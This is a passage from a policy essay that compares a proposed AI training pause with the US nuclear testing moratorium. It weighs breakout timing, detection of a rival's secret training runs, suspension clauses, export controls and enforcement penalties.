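The United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a nuclear test, by the official estimate. An AI company that paused would keep its chips, code and staff, and could probably begin a large training run within weeks. A threat to resume is therefore more believable for AI than it was for nuclear testing after 1996, though a rival could restart just as quickly.

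Whether a pause is safe for the leader then depends mainly on how soon it discovers a breach. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, a rival cheats for *T* months before anyone acts, the leader needs another *R* months to restart, and secrecy slows the rival to a fraction *f* of its normal speed. The leader stays ahead if *f* × (*T* + *R*) is less than *L*.

If the leader is six months ahead, needs one month to restart and faces a rival working at full speed, it has less than five months to find the breach, confirm it and act. If secrecy cuts the rival to a quarter of normal speed, the leader has just under 23 months. The United States took more than five and a half years to accuse China publicly of the 2020 test. At quarter speed, a rival would gain almost 17 months in that time, more than the lead Amodei describes.

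AI development is easy to restart, which is another reason to prefer a suspension to a permanent release. A one-year suspension of the nuclear test ban would have expired before the laboratories were ready to test, but a 180-day suspension of an AI pause is long enough to be useful. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. A suspension also lets the two sides return to the pause if the breach was small or the evidence was wrong.

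But the effects of suspending the pause would outlast the 180 days, because a company that trained a new model in that time would still have it afterwards. Clinton could ignore China's 1993 test without losing anything, but a president who suspended the AI pause by mistake might not be able to undo the harm. Congress could limit the damage by allowing American training runs no larger than the rival's run that prompted the suspension. Someone would then have to estimate the size of that hidden run, which is the same difficulty that Trump's demand for parity in nuclear testing raises.

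Some advocates of a pause would reject any release from it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) holds that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If that is right, American companies gain nothing by joining a race that China has started. Amodei disagrees because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small and that it matters who builds superhuman AI first. A reciprocity clause makes sense only for people who fear losing the race at least as much as running it. Nuclear testing never required this choice, because an American test in response to India's would have been provocative but would not have endangered humanity.

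### What the leader gives up, and what companies give up

The United States could stop testing in 1992 and keep its advantage because its weapons and test data stayed useful. AI models become outdated much faster, so the leader has to keep building new ones to stay ahead, and a pause would prevent that.

Who benefits from a pause depends on the kind of limit it sets. If each side must stay at its current level, the United States keeps its lead and China has little reason to agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. If both sides may train up to a common ceiling, China can legally catch up while American companies stand still. Subsection (a) caps the size of new runs, but American companies could keep using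 any larger models they already had, and China would probably object to that.

Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls, even though Chinese models are not far behind. This lead is some help to a government that wants to pause, because it leaves China fewer chips to spare for a hidden training run and so makes *f* in the calculation above smaller. But a Chinese negotiator would ask for an end to the controls in return for a deal, and ending them would remove part of the protection that made the pause tolerable.

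The federal government paid for every American nuclear test, so Congress could stop them by withholding money. AI companies spend their own money, so a pause on them needs a prohibition with penalties. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the Sanders–Casar bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years, which Sanders says he modelled on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

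Anthropic's six-week delay did not oblige Google to wait, and competitors that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for this reason. A statute that stopped every company on the same day would make exemptions unnecessary, and companies could keep selling the models they had already released. The weapons laboratories accepted the end of testing more easily once they knew their budgets were secure, but AI companies would have no such guarantee, because their investors put in money expecting better models.

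### Does the comparison hold?

One argument against using section 507 as a model for an AI pause is that the United States had little need to resume nuclear testing. India's 1998 tests met the law's condition for resuming, but presidents of both parties continued the moratorium because the warheads worked and a few foreign explosions did not threaten the American lead. It therefore mattered little that the trigger was vague and that nobody was assigned to judge whether it had been met. In AI, a rival's secret breach could decide who leads, outsiders might not notice it, and the leader would be giving up the source of its advantage by pausing. The moratorium's survival gives Congress little evidence about how a reciprocity clause would work in an AI pause, where much more would depend on it.

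This is a strong objection, and no wording of subsection (d) can remove it. The best reply is that monitors need to detect only breaches large enough to overturn the lead before the United States can respond. Supporters of the test-ban treaty made the same argument about tests too small for monitors to identify, since they thought a rival would learn little from them. For now, the largest training runs need so many chips that a government would struggle to hide one. Congress could use a much higher threshold than 10²⁵, keep the first pause well under six months, and extend it only after auditors had begun work in both countries.

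The reply is convincing for huge training runs but much less so for research. As developers learn to get more from the same number of operations, a run of a size that is harmless this year may be dangerous in three years, and it will be no easier to detect. Nuclear monitors never faced this problem, because a bomb designer learns roughly as much from a hidden ten-ton test now as he would have in 1995. If a department lowered the threshold each year to keep up, it would soon have to cover runs too small for anyone to check from abroad.

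Section 507 may be a better guide to starting a pause than to policing one. The halt was already in force in 1993, so those who wanted to test had to justify resuming. Developers would likewise have to justify ending a short AI pause, and negotiators would have something to extend. This would work only if the president used the time to negotiate, and Trump has said he wants to encourage the technology the clause would hold back.
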